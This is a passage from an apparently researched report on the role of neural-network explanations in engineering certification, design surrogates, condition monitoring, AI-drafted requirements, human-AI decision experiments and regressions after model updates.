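ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality. It addresses hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design is inadequate for the situation, as when a working camera and a correctly installed network miss a pedestrian in low sun. Engineers classify situations as known or unknown and as hazardous or not, then try to shrink both hazardous groups through analysis, design changes and testing. They can do this without explaining the network's individual outputs, although an explanation might help them discover an unknown hazard.

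ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which has a lower status than a full international standard. It requires engineers to derive safety requirements for the AI element, specify and manage its data, and build an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The properties they specify can include explainability, as well as others such as robustness and generalisation.

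UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, centres on the safety case and does not prescribe a particular technology or a fixed set of tests. So under both ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600, an explanation is one form of evidence among several.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies across industries and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires these systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", where a deployer is an organisation that uses the system. The system's instructions for use must cover its accuracy, limitations and known risks, and, where applicable, its technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

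Article 14 requires effective human oversight. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it.

Neither article requires the provider to give the reasons behind every output. Telling a deployer that a detector misses one pedestrian in 50 after dark could help them use it appropriately without revealing anything about how it works. Article 86 comes closer to a right to reasons, since it lets people significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions ask for the main elements of the decision and the role AI played in it. It applies to areas such as employment and credit, but excludes safety components of critical infrastructure.

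The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026) summarises the changes in the AI Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems, including those used in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI safety components in products that fall under certain EU product laws.

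How the duties reach a product depends on which product law covers it:

- **Aircraft and motor vehicles:** Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly. Instead, the EU has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes AI rules under its aviation and vehicle legislation.
- **Machinery:** the Act originally applied directly. Matheson reports that the Omnibus carves machinery out, after long disagreement in the negotiations, so manufacturers will presumably have to look to machinery law for equivalent duties.
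- **Lifts and some other products:** the Act applies directly from the 2028 date.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to aircraft through Article 108 and EASA. On its page about NPA 2025-07, EASA presents the proposal as its response to these requirements. Waller's presentation in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists the agency's ethics objectives alongside the Act's articles on risk, data, transparency and oversight. Aircraft manufacturers will therefore face EASA's version of the transparency requirement, which distinguishes between engineers and end users.

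| Rules | Status in October 2026 | Place of explanation | Main alternatives or additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, applied to projects through special conditions | Expected for engineers and investigators, and for end users from Level 1B | Learning assurance, monitoring, recording, risk mitigation |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, awaiting responses to comments | Included in the proposed framework | AI assurance, human oversight |
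| FAA roadmap | Published plan | No requirement of its own | Existing rules, applied to each project |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Not settled until publication | Development and assurance process |
| ISO 21448 | Published standard | Not required | Scenario analysis and testing |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published specification | One form of evidence | Data, robustness, safety argument |
| UL 4600 | Published standard | One form of evidence | Safety case |
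| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Law, with duties from 2027 and 2028 | Mandatory information for interpreting outputs, but not reasons for each one | Instructions for use, human oversight |

### What has been approved

The aviation project with the longest public record is PilotEye, a traffic detection system by Daedalean and the US avionics manufacturer Avidyne. A neural network looks for aircraft and other hazards in camera images and shows them to the pilot. According to Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*, Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft, and EASA reviewed the project at the same time. Daedalean has since applied to EASA for a helicopter version, Ailumina Vista. According to the company, as reported by the aviation news outlet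 AIN (2025), both agencies were willing to treat the process as a test case for machine learning.

Both versions are to meet Level C, according to a later article by AIN (2025), so they fall within EASA's limit. EASA also gives an enhanced traffic display as an example of a Level 1A system, so the pilot needs no more explanation than an existing display would give. The pilot can look out of the window to check for an aircraft the network reports, and should still be keeping watch for any it misses, though perhaps less carefully after months of accurate warnings.

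The argument for approval can therefore rest on learning assurance and the pilot's role. Daedalean helped develop learning assurance through joint projects with EASA, which produced the W-shaped process. As a result, the company knows unusually well what the agency expects, and applicants who had no part in designing the method have not yet tested it much.

Approval has taken longer than its supporters expected. *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* (Warwick) gave early 2025 as the expected date for Daedalean's system. In October 2024 EASA's AI programme manager said that the agency's framework would allow it to certify a Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). Another article by Dubois, *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, named runway-overrun warning systems as a possible first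 application, followed by traffic detection, over the next 12 months. But in October 2025 AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that nobody had yet certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation. EASA's status paper of September 2026 describes guidance, research and rulemaking, and mentions no approved product.

Road vehicles have gone further, under rules that judge the behaviour of the whole system. In December 2021 the German authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which drives the car in slow motorway traffic, under UN Regulation No. 157. That approval relies on driving tests and an audit of the manufacturer's safety documents. Such systems almost certainly use neural networks to interpret camera images, but the approval covers the driving system and not the network separately. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles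 against federal standards, so no federal authority has to approve a network before it goes on the road.

Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told AOPA that the certification process was so unusual because no practical test of the new certification concepts had begun before his company's project. He was describing a lack of precedent, not a lack of explainability. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in a US transport repository, similarly describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence. A readable model would remove some of that uncertainty. EASA reports that some applicants are moving towards knowledge-based AI, which reasons from facts and rules written by people, because of the demands of aviation safety.

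## Engineering decisions that rest on a network's output

Certification rules mostly concern networks inside a product. Engineers also use networks to help them decide how to design, build and maintain products. A missing explanation matters little if an engineer can easily check the network's output in another way, but some outputs are hard to check before the decision takes effect.

### Surrogate models and the best-looking design

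A surrogate model is a fast approximation of a slow simulation or a physical test. Engineers run the full simulation on some designs, train a network on the results, and use the network to predict the results for the others. They then decide which designs to study further and eventually which one to build.

Suppose a car manufacturer is looking for a body shape with low drag. One full simulation takes five hours, so simulating 10,000 candidate designs would take 50,000 hours. A network can predict the drag of all of them in minutes. The engineers don't know that every design has the same true drag, 100 in arbitrary units. The network's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2.

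The lowest of 10,000 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 3.85 standard deviations below the mean. The best-looking design therefore has a predicted drag of about

100 − 3.85 × 2 = 92.3

The design's true drag is 100, so the apparent reduction of nearly 8% is a prediction error. A test on randomly chosen designs would confirm that the network is fairly accurate. The error is large here because the team chose the design with the lowest predicted drag, which was the one whose drag the network underestimated most. Searching more designs makes this error larger. The lowest predicted drag would be about 95.0 among 100 designs and about 90.3 among a million.

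The remedy is to run the full simulation on a shortlist. The 20 designs with the best predictions, which range from about 92.3 to 94.2, take 100 hours to simulate. If the simulation is accurate, it returns a value of 100 for each design, and the team discovers the mistake without knowing why the network made any of its predictions.

Real designs usually differ in drag. If their true drag also varied with a standard deviation of 2, the predictions would have a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83. The lowest prediction would be about 89.1, and on average half of the apparent improvement would be real, giving a true drag of about 94.6. The surrogate would then have been useful even though the predicted improvement was too large. An engineer can anticipate this overestimate by measuring the surrogate's errors on designs kept back from training.

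An explanation would add very little if the errors were independent. An attribution method would still produce scores, perhaps a high one for the roof angle, and these could make an imaginary improvement more convincing. But similar designs often share an error. For example, if most of the training designs with a steep rear window also had a smooth underbody, the network might predict low drag from the window when the underbody was the cause. Designs with steep windows could then fill the shortlist. The full simulation would show that these designs perform worse than predicted, but not what to try instead. If an explanation pointed to the window, the team could test its effect by simulating pairs of designs that differ only in the window.

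According to Vinuesa and colleagues, a main use of explanations in design optimisation is to show which variables or regions drive performance. Explanations may also suggest improvements beyond those the model proposes. Engineers can already get some of this information from older methods such as sensitivity analysis, which calculates how the result changes with each design variable.

Checking the shortlist does not reveal good designs that the network rejected. If the network overestimates the drag of every design with covered wheels, none of those designs will reach the shortlist. The team could simulate a random sample of the rejected designs. If none of 100 sampled designs beats the chosen one, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of all the rejected designs would beat it, but that could still be almost 300 designs. An explanation showing that the network penalises wheel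 covers could help the team find the mistake sooner.

The full simulation may also be wrong. In his article for INCOSE's June 2026 issue, Daniel Selva of Texas A&M University warns that optimisation algorithms are good at exploiting weaknesses in engineers' models, such as missing physics or constraints. If the simulation leaves out crosswinds, a shape that is unstable in them will still pass. Explaining the surrogate would not fix this, because the surrogate has correctly learned from an incomplete simulation.

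### Condition monitoring and remaining life

Condition monitoring uses sensor readings to detect developing faults in a machine, and related models predict how long a part will last. The engineer then has to decide whether to stop the machine, replace the part at the next service or keep the machine running. *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (Lee, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from periodic maintenance towards models that give a warning before a failure. This can reduce sudden shutdowns and maintenance costs.

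An engineer can check a fault warning by opening the machine, though this is often much more expensive than rerunning a simulation. A prediction of remaining life is harder to check. If a network predicts that a bearing will last another 40 hours and the engineer replaces it, nobody learns whether it would have lasted 40 hours or 4,000 unless someone runs it to failure on a test rig. Wear on the old bearing offers some evidence. If the network predicts a long life, the engineer usually leaves the machine closed and may discover a mistake only when the bearing fails.

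Without a reason for a warning, engineers may not know where to look or which warnings to take seriously. Suppose that 10 of a company's 1,000 pumps have a developing fault. The network flags nine of them, but also about 50 (5%) of the healthy pumps. Only nine of the roughly 59 warnings, or 15%, are real, and engineers cannot tell which from a list of pump numbers alone. If a warning came with the reading that triggered it, a technician might see that one temperature sensor reads 300 degrees while its neighbours read 60, and replace the sensor without opening the pump.

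Knowing which readings triggered a warning does not always allow an engineer to identify the fault. Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, describe many engineering diagnoses as ill-posed inverse problems, in which the engineer has to work backwards from effects to causes and the data may fit several causes. Excess vibration, for example, can come from a worn bearing or a misaligned shaft. The technician would still have to find out which, even with a perfectly faithful explanation of the network.

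Lee and colleagues also report that a model trained on one machine, production line or factory often performs poorly on another, where conditions differ and there are few labelled examples. An engineer moving a pump monitor to a new site would want to know whether it has learned the sound of a failing bearing or the hum of a nearby compressor. Without that information, the engineer has to run a separate trial at the new site.

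A factory can test a model's predictions by continuing its old checks for a while. Mević and Krivić, in *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0*, interviewed four process engineers at the chip manufacturer Infineon about *virtual metrology*, in which a model predicts a property such as film thickness from process data, so that nobody has to measure it. One engineer would first run the AI alongside the existing procedures and compare the results. Every prediction can then be checked against a measurement, which is not possible when a model predicts a bearing's failure and nobody runs the bearing until it fails.

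The engineers thought that AI could replace some routine measurements, but not their judgement in developing new manufacturing recipes. They also wanted explanations, mostly so that when something goes wrong, they can find out why and "where to look for errors". The interviews lasted about 15 minutes each. Because AI played little part in the engineers' daily work, their answers mostly describe what they expect to need.

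### Language models that draft requirements and architectures

Engineers use language models to turn written needs into requirements, and requirements into diagrams of a system's parts and their interactions. They then accept, correct or discard the model's drafts. A mistake they accept can affect much of the later design and testing, which build on those drafts.

An engineer can check a draft against its source text, although wrong statements are easier to notice than missing ones. In *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement*, Shah, Hussein and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten requirements engineers in regulated industries, including aerospace, cars and medical devices. Seven used AI tools to produce design diagrams, and three had stopped using them. The tools could draft a diagram in minutes, but nine of the ten engineers complained of unexplained results.

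The tool omitted one engineer's requirement that the system should pause, without warning. Another engineer found that diagrams lacked interactions between a braking system and the central controller. Some teams spent weeks checking flagged interactions by hand, which used up much of the time they had hoped to save.

Ordinary traceability would have exposed the missing pause, because the requirement for it would have had no link to the diagram. The team could have found the omission without knowing why the tool made it. Knowing the reason could still help the team predict other omissions. For instance, if the tool tends to drop requirements that contain the word "unless", the team can check those first.

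Shah and colleagues recommend features including source tracing, which links each part of a draft to the text it came from, and justifications for the tool's decisions. Source links are probably more useful for checking, because an engineer can follow a link and see whether the requirement supports the diagram, whereas a written justification may not match what the model computed. But an element the model left out has no link, so the team still has to start from the list of requirements to find omissions.

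Some of the complaints have little to do with opacity. One engineer said that the tools miss fail-safes and ignore timing constraints, and these faults would make a design poor even if the tool explained every choice. The study appeared in July 2025, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. It recruited a convenience sample of ten engineers through LinkedIn, so their answers do not show how common these problems are.

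An article in INCOSE's June issue describes DEMA-LLM, a tool that compares data items from different parts of an organisation, such as a field in a database and a phrase in an email, and recommends whether to treat them as the same thing. It can also defer to a human analyst. It supplies a short rationale, a confidence estimate and links to the source records with each recommendation. The analyst makes the decision.

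In an early test on synthetic data, the tool recognised none of 12 matching pairs that came from different kinds of source. The developers realised they had never specified that a match could cross from one kind of source to another. After they added this rule to the instructions and review logic, the tool recognised ten of the pairs. The rationales may have helped them find the omission, but the article does not report this. In another test, about 90–95% of the matches recommended by a cloud-based version were correct, compared with about 80% for one local model. Both figures are based on only tens of recommendations.

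SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report v2.1* (2026) summarises a workshop at which engineers discussed similar uses. It predicts that systems engineers will spend less time building models and more time directing people and AI, with "cognitive checkpoints" where a person has to validate the output. SERC acknowledges that Google's Gemini partly generated the report's key points, so readers of those points are also relying on a network's output, though they can check it against the rest of the report.

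### Who signs for the decision

An engineer who signs off a design takes responsibility for it. The review by Cunha and colleagues grew out of a round table at a Brazilian mechanical engineering congress in November 2025. They treat traceability and accountability as non-negotiable, because mechanical engineers' decisions end up in physical objects that can hurt people. They accept that engineers will use AI and ask under what conditions they should. In addition to accurate predictions, they call for validation, a measure of uncertainty and monitoring in use.

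Lee and colleagues report that the opacity of deep networks makes it hard for engineers to fully understand or trust their outputs, particularly when the stakes are high. They also list other obstacles to adoption in factories, including noisy data, physical laws that are hard to build into a model, and AI that is difficult to connect to existing equipment. Most of these other obstacles would remain even if the networks were perfectly explainable.

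The engineers at Infineon were clear that responsibility cannot pass to the software. One said, "we can't hold the system itself accountable". They wanted responsibility to rest with the people or departments that deploy and use the system, and thought management should settle this beforehand. This is sensible, and a company can do it even if nobody can explain the model, but it does not give the responsible person a basis for the decision.

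In the drag example, the engineer has a good basis for signing off on the chosen body shape without explaining the network's predictions. The evidence for the shape comes from the full simulation and later from a wind tunnel. The surrogate network only affected which designs the team looked at.

Approving an extension to a bearing's service life is much harder when the only basis is a network's prediction that it will last another 2,000 hours. The engineer has no second calculation to check the prediction against, and relies on the network's record with other bearings. That record may be good enough if this bearing resembles the earlier ones, and knowing the reason for the prediction would help the engineer judge whether it does.

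An engineer who has time to read AI-drafted requirements properly can sign them and take responsibility for them, as with a junior colleague's draft. If a manager allows four hours to review 400 generated requirements, the engineer has 36 seconds for each, and the signature means very little. Attaching an explanation to every requirement would give the engineer more to read.

Engineers also have to justify decisions to other people. One participant told Shah and colleagues that the team did not show AI-generated outputs to outside stakeholders "because we can't explain them properly". Engineers can run a second simulation to establish that a car's drag is 95, but they cannot use it to explain to a sceptical customer why the team chose that family of shapes over another.

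### What engineers mean by an explanation

Research on what systems engineers want from an explanation is at an early stage. Cabrera and colleagues selected 24 papers for their survey of systems engineering applied to AI-based systems. Of these, 21 dealt with whether systems meet their requirements and work reliably, and only a little over 30% dealt with interpretability and accountability.

Much of the other evidence comes from related professions. *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* reports interviews with 14 machine learning practitioners from 11 companies, who had different views of what explainability is. Participants in the think-aloud sessions at Daimler Truck could not agree on this either. Those sessions were the first phase of a longer project. In the remaining phases, Habiba and colleagues plan to use the results to design a framework for writing explainability requirements,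 then evaluate it with practitioners.

The explanations people need probably differ by role as well as by profession. Two of the engineers at Infineon kept existing processes running, and two developed new ones. Mević and Krivić conclude that these groups need different explanations. Someone keeping a production line running may only want to know which sensor to check, while a developer wants to know whether the model still holds outside the usual settings. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but two people in each group are too few to establish it.

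### Whether explanations improve decisions

Interviews can show that people want explanations, but testing whether explanations help them decide takes an experiment. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser et al., 2024) reports one from a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Each worker had 35 minutes to inspect pictures of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective, and approve or reject each board. All the workers saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI score from 0 to 100. A random half also saw a heatmap marking possible defects the AI had detected. The final sample of 48 workers made 9,600 assessments.

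The researchers repeated the experiment online with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed one. The main measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of people's accuracy on good items and their accuracy on bad ones.

| Measure | AI score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
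| Factory: defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Factory: correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Factory: wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Radiology: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Radiology: lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Radiology: correct AI predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% | – |
| Radiology: wrong AI predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | – |

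In the factory, the heatmap made workers more accurate without slowing them down. By these figures, a typical worker without it missed five of the 28 defective boards and rejected about eight good ones, while a typical worker with it missed two and rejected about one. Both groups took about five seconds per board.

The explanation in this experiment was unusually easy to check. The heatmap marked places where a board differed from a faultless one, so a worker could compare the marked spot with the reference picture and see whether a component was missing. It is less clear that a chart of influential sensors would help someone judge a bearing's remaining life, because no visual check would settle the question. Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of task and one kind of explanation, and that defects were more common in the experiment than in the workers' normal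 job.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It compares performance using Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

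This does not contradict the factory result. Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments that offered explanations with experiments that did not, and the two sets of experiments also differed in tasks, participants and AI systems. Senoner and colleagues gave two randomly assigned groups the same pictures and scores, so their evidence is stronger for that task. The wider analysis is mainly a reason not to assume that explanations will help everywhere.

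Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their earlier analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find 420 papers and extract 1,955 results. Overall, people working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results where the AI's performance alone was also measured, the combination again did worse than the better of people alone or the AI alone (g = −0.35).

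This time explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002). The paper reports no such link for the tougher comparison with the better of the two. It describes this part of the analysis as exploratory because experiments with explanations may have had other features that helped. The automatic extraction could also have introduced errors, and it was checked on only 30 papers at each stage. The result does not establish that explanations caused the gains, but it is a reason to test them again with newer systems.

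People's own skill at a task may matter more than the explanation. The 2024 analysis describes an experiment in which an AI was 73% accurate on two tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds in pictures, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task know better when to trust their own judgement. An engineer who cannot estimate drag as well as the surrogate should therefore be cautious about overruling it by instinct, and use the full simulation instead.

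### Accepting wrong advice

Over-reliance means accepting a system's advice without enough scrutiny. The Siemens workers who saw only a score mainly had the opposite problem of ignoring good advice. An explanation can reduce one of these problems and increase the other.

This may have happened to the radiologists. Those with heatmaps followed more of the AI's correct predictions, but they overruled only 50.8% of its wrong ones, compared with 57.7% for those without heatmaps. The reported accuracy implies that the AI was wrong about only five of the 50 X-rays, so this difference could easily depend on the particular X-rays used. The factory AI was also wrong about only five of the 200 circuit boards, so the more encouraging factory figure has the same weakness.

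If the effect is real, whether it matters depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The AI was right about 90% of the X-rays, so for every 100 X-rays, the heatmap led radiologists to accept about 8.7 more correct predictions (0.9 × 9.7) and about 0.7 more wrong ones (0.1 × 6.9). This is a net benefit if all mistakes are equally harmful, but a net harm if accepting a wrong prediction is more than about 13 times as harmful as overruling a correct one. The radiologists found the same share of lesions with and without the heatmap, so the experiment does not show this harm in practice. But when inspecting turbine blades, an accident caused by a missed crack may be far more than 13 times as harmful as an unnecessary inspection.

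The design of an assistant can also make people trust it more than they should. SERC's report suggests that users' trust depends as much on qualities such as empathy and clear communication as on technical accuracy. It presents this as a reason to build assistants that communicate well. Doing so will probably increase their use, but it may also make users less likely to doubt an assistant when it leaves out a requirement.

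A team can measure its over-reliance on an AI by planting mistakes in the AI's work. Suppose it removes 20 elements from a set of AI-drafted diagrams, and reviewers who have not been told what was removed notice 15 of the omissions, or 75%. If they also find six omissions that the AI made, the best estimate is that it made eight and two remain. This assumes that the planted omissions are as hard to find as the real ones. The team could run the test with and without explanations, and keep the explanations only if reviewers find more omissions with them.

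### What engineers learn when an assistant explores designs

Engineers may learn less when they use an assistant, even if its advice is good. Selva argues that exploring designs is partly a way of learning about a problem. By comparing many designs, engineers discover which variables matter, which goals conflict and where their models are unreliable. They use this knowledge to correct the models, justify the final choice and start the next project better informed.

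Selva reports a study in which nine engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory designed groups of Earth-observing satellites with Daphne, an AI assistant. The engineers and Daphne together found better designs than either did alone. But a test afterwards showed that the engineers knew less about the design problem when they had used the assistant. In another study, on truss design, more automation led to better designs but less learning.

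Researchers measure this learning by asking, for example, which of two designs is more likely to be on the Pareto front, the set of designs that can't get better in one respect without getting worse in another. In a study of 11 people at PhD level, scores on most types of question agreed reasonably well with each other and with the participants' own assessment of what they had learned.

The loss is not inevitable, since in a different satellite study, people who used the assistant more also learned more. Adapting the assistant to an engineer's stated goals, especially to help test hypotheses, improved learning but reduced performance. Simply making people stop and reflect did not necessarily help. Among 22 people with different levels of expertise, novices seemed to benefit from more explanations and hypothesis testing, while experts may have needed less of both.

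Selva suggests that time pressure may explain part of the conflict between learning and performance. Several of the studies gave people a fixed period, often 10 to 30 minutes. Testing an idea about a design problem often takes time because it means trying designs that are unlikely to be the best. Over a project lasting months, engineers might recover that time by making better choices later, but these studies were too short to test this.

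There may also be a longer-term problem. In the review by Cunha and colleagues, Scotti asks who will supply the knowledge that AI systems build on if engineers stop producing it. The drag example suggests a more immediate problem. The car passed the full simulation even though it was unstable in crosswinds, and an explanation of the surrogate could not have revealed this. Somebody on the team had to know enough about cars to ask whether the simulation included crosswinds, and an engineer who had spent weeks comparing shapes by hand would be more likely to ask.

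## Diagnosing failures and updating a network in service

When a system in service fails, engineers have to find the cause before they can repair it. They can usually trace a failure in conventional software to a particular place in the program, but with a neural network they often have to guess what in the training data caused it. They then make the repair by replacing the whole network.

### Two repairs compared

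Suppose drivers report that cars with the conventional anti-lock controller stop late after a change of tyres. The repair might go as follows:

1. On a test track, separate equipment shows that the controller releases brake pressure at a slip of 0.25 instead of 0.2.
2. The controller's own log shows a slip of 0.2 at that instant. The formula s = (v − ωr)/v has only three inputs, so at least one of them must be wrong.
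3. The car's speed was 20 metres per second and the wheel was turning at 50 radians per second, and both readings are correct. The program has a wheel radius of 0.32 metres, but the new tyres have a radius of 0.30. The program therefore calculates a rim speed of 16 and a slip of 0.2, when the true values are 15 and 0.25.
4. The engineer corrects the radius, finds every other function that uses it, and repeats the tests of those functions.

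Engineers can confirm the diagnosis by arithmetic before changing the program, because the wrong radius accounts for the whole error. Many software faults are much harder to find than this one. A careful team may still rerun all its tests after correcting the radius, but it can work out which results the change could affect.

Now suppose a pedestrian detector misses people carrying umbrellas:

1. The engineers run the network on a saved image and reproduce the miss.
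2. They look for a cause. The training data may have contained few umbrellas, rain may have blurred the image, or the people labelling the images may have treated half-hidden pedestrians inconsistently. An attribution map might suggest the umbrella, and the engineers can test this by erasing it from the picture.
3. Suppose the network then detects the pedestrian. The engineers still don't know which weights to change, so they collect 2,000 pictures of people with umbrellas and retrain the network.
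4. The new network detects these people, but the engineers have to repeat all the earlier tests, as after any retraining.

The successful retraining is only weak evidence that a shortage of umbrellas in the training data caused the fault. Retraining with another random seed, or with 2,000 extra pictures of any rainy street, might have corrected the same cases. The team could check by training a comparison network on 2,000 extra rainy pictures without umbrellas. If that network also detects people with umbrellas, the original diagnosis was probably wrong, and the fault may reappear in other situations.

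### "Changing anything changes everything"

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, 2015) describes the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The paper contrasts machine learning with modular software, where firm boundaries between parts let engineers change one part in isolation. A learned model mixes its inputs, so a change in one can alter how the model uses all the others. The principle also applies to training settings, the choice of data and the point at which training stops.

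Replacing one sensor can change the weight a model gives to another, even when the model has only two weights. Suppose a model estimates a machine's temperature from two thermometers whose errors are independent and equally large. Training gives each thermometer a weight of about 0.5. The factory then replaces the first thermometer with one whose typical error is half as large, and retrains the model. The most accurate weights are inversely proportional to the square of the typical error, so they become 0.8 and 0.2. The second thermometer's weight has fallen by more than half, although the thermometer itself hasn't changed. If the new thermometer later reads 10 degrees too high, the estimate will be wrong by 8 degrees, whereas the same fault in the old one would have caused an error of 5 degrees.

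The thermometer model is easy to explain, so opacity doesn't cause its entanglement. Pullum reproduces a taxonomy by Belani and colleagues that likewise lists entanglement and interpretability as separate problems. But because the thermometer model is readable, an engineer can calculate the side effect in advance, whereas in a network with millions of weights, engineers have to test for side effects.

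Changing one model can also affect another. Suppose a manufacturer trains a small second model to correct its pedestrian detector's outputs for a new country. If the manufacturer later improves the detector, the second model may go on correcting mistakes that the detector no longer makes. Sculley and colleagues warn that a chain of such corrections can reach a deadlock, in which improving any one model makes the whole system worse. They suggest keeping fixed versions of the inputs a model depends on and measuring its performance separately on different parts of the data. They aimed to make engineers aware of these problems, so measurements of how much an update changes have to come from other work.

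### What an update fixes and what it breaks

Suppose an old model is right on 95% of 1,000 test cases and its replacement is right on 96%. If their errors are independent, the new model gets 38 (4%) of the old model's 950 correct cases wrong and fixes 48 (96%) of its 50 errors.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 912 | 38 | 950 |
| Old model wrong | 48 | 2 | 50 |
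| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

The new model makes 40 mistakes, ten fewer than the old model, but 38 of them are on cases the old model got right. Software engineers call an update that breaks something that used to work a *regression*. Machine learning researchers call each of the 38 broken cases a *negative flip*.

*Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) describes two measures of this. Backward trust compatibility is the share of the old model's correct answers that stay correct, here 912 out of 950, or 96%. Backward error compatibility is the share of the new model's mistakes that the old model also made, here two out of 40, or 5%. The second figure matters to people who have learned from experience which of a model's answers to check, because after this update they would be checking the wrong ones.

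With the same two accuracy scores, the update could break anywhere from 0 to 40 cases, so independent errors are close to the worst case. Networks trained on similar data tend to get the same cases wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) measured negative flips in image classifiers after several kinds of update, including a larger network, more training images and more categories. Without countermeasures, the updates broke between 3.6% and 8% of all test cases, which was 19% to 42% of what independent errors would have produced. At the same proportions, the update in the example above would break about 7 to 16 cases and fix about 17 to 26. This is only a rough guide, because the classifiers in the study were much less accurate than 95%.

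Negative flips occurred even when the researchers made no deliberate changes. They trained the same type of network twice on the same images, and both versions had an error rate of about 30%. But on 6.4% of the test images, the first version was right and the second was wrong. Starting the second version's training from the first version's weights did not eliminate negative flips.

Regressions also make it harder to tell whether an update is an improvement. Suppose an update fixes 48 cases and breaks 38, for a net gain of ten. If the old and new models were equally good and disagreed on 86 cases, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. An update that fixed 12 cases and broke two would also gain ten, but with only 14 disagreements, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 80.

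Similar regressions occur in language models. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On one set of programming problems, the older versions solved between 43 and 125, and each newer version failed 10 to 17 of those its predecessor had solved. In another example, an older Qwen model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor chose the howler monkey.

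The wording of a prompt can affect how much an update breaks. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested language models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 produced a regression rate of 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another. One update in the Qwen family had a rate of 22.6%. The manufacturer that sorts complaints with a language model could make such an update by changing one line, the model's name. It should therefore compare the two models' answers on its own complaints before switching, even if the new model does better on public benchmarks.

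*MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips in language model updates that brought smaller performance gains. Replacing a model with a slightly better one may therefore cause more errors on inputs the old model handled correctly than the small difference in scores suggests.

### Reducing regressions

One remedy is to penalise the new model during training for departing from the old one where the old one was right. Yan and colleagues call their version *focal distillation*. It adds this penalty to the usual training error:

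Σ [α + β · cᵢ] · D(newᵢ, oldᵢ)

D measures the difference between the two models' outputs for training example i, and cᵢ is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. With the values the researchers usually chose, α = 1 and β = 5, a difference counts six times as much where the old model was right as where it was wrong.

Focal distillation trains a new network to stay close to the old one. In an update from ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50, it reduced negative flips, the images that the old network classified correctly and the new one gets wrong, from 4.89% to 2.92% of test images. The new network's overall error rate was slightly higher than with an ordinary update, at 26.53% compared with 25.85%. These figures imply that, per 10,000 images, the ordinary update breaks 489 cases and fixes 928, while focal distillation breaks 292 and fixes 663. Keeping the new network close to the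 old one therefore also preserves some of the old mistakes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful the new mistakes would be compared with the old ones.

Focal distillation helped much less when the new network had to learn 500 additional categories, reducing negative flips only from 8.05% to 7.37%. A manufacturer that teaches its detector to recognise electric scooters should therefore not expect the method to prevent most negative flips.

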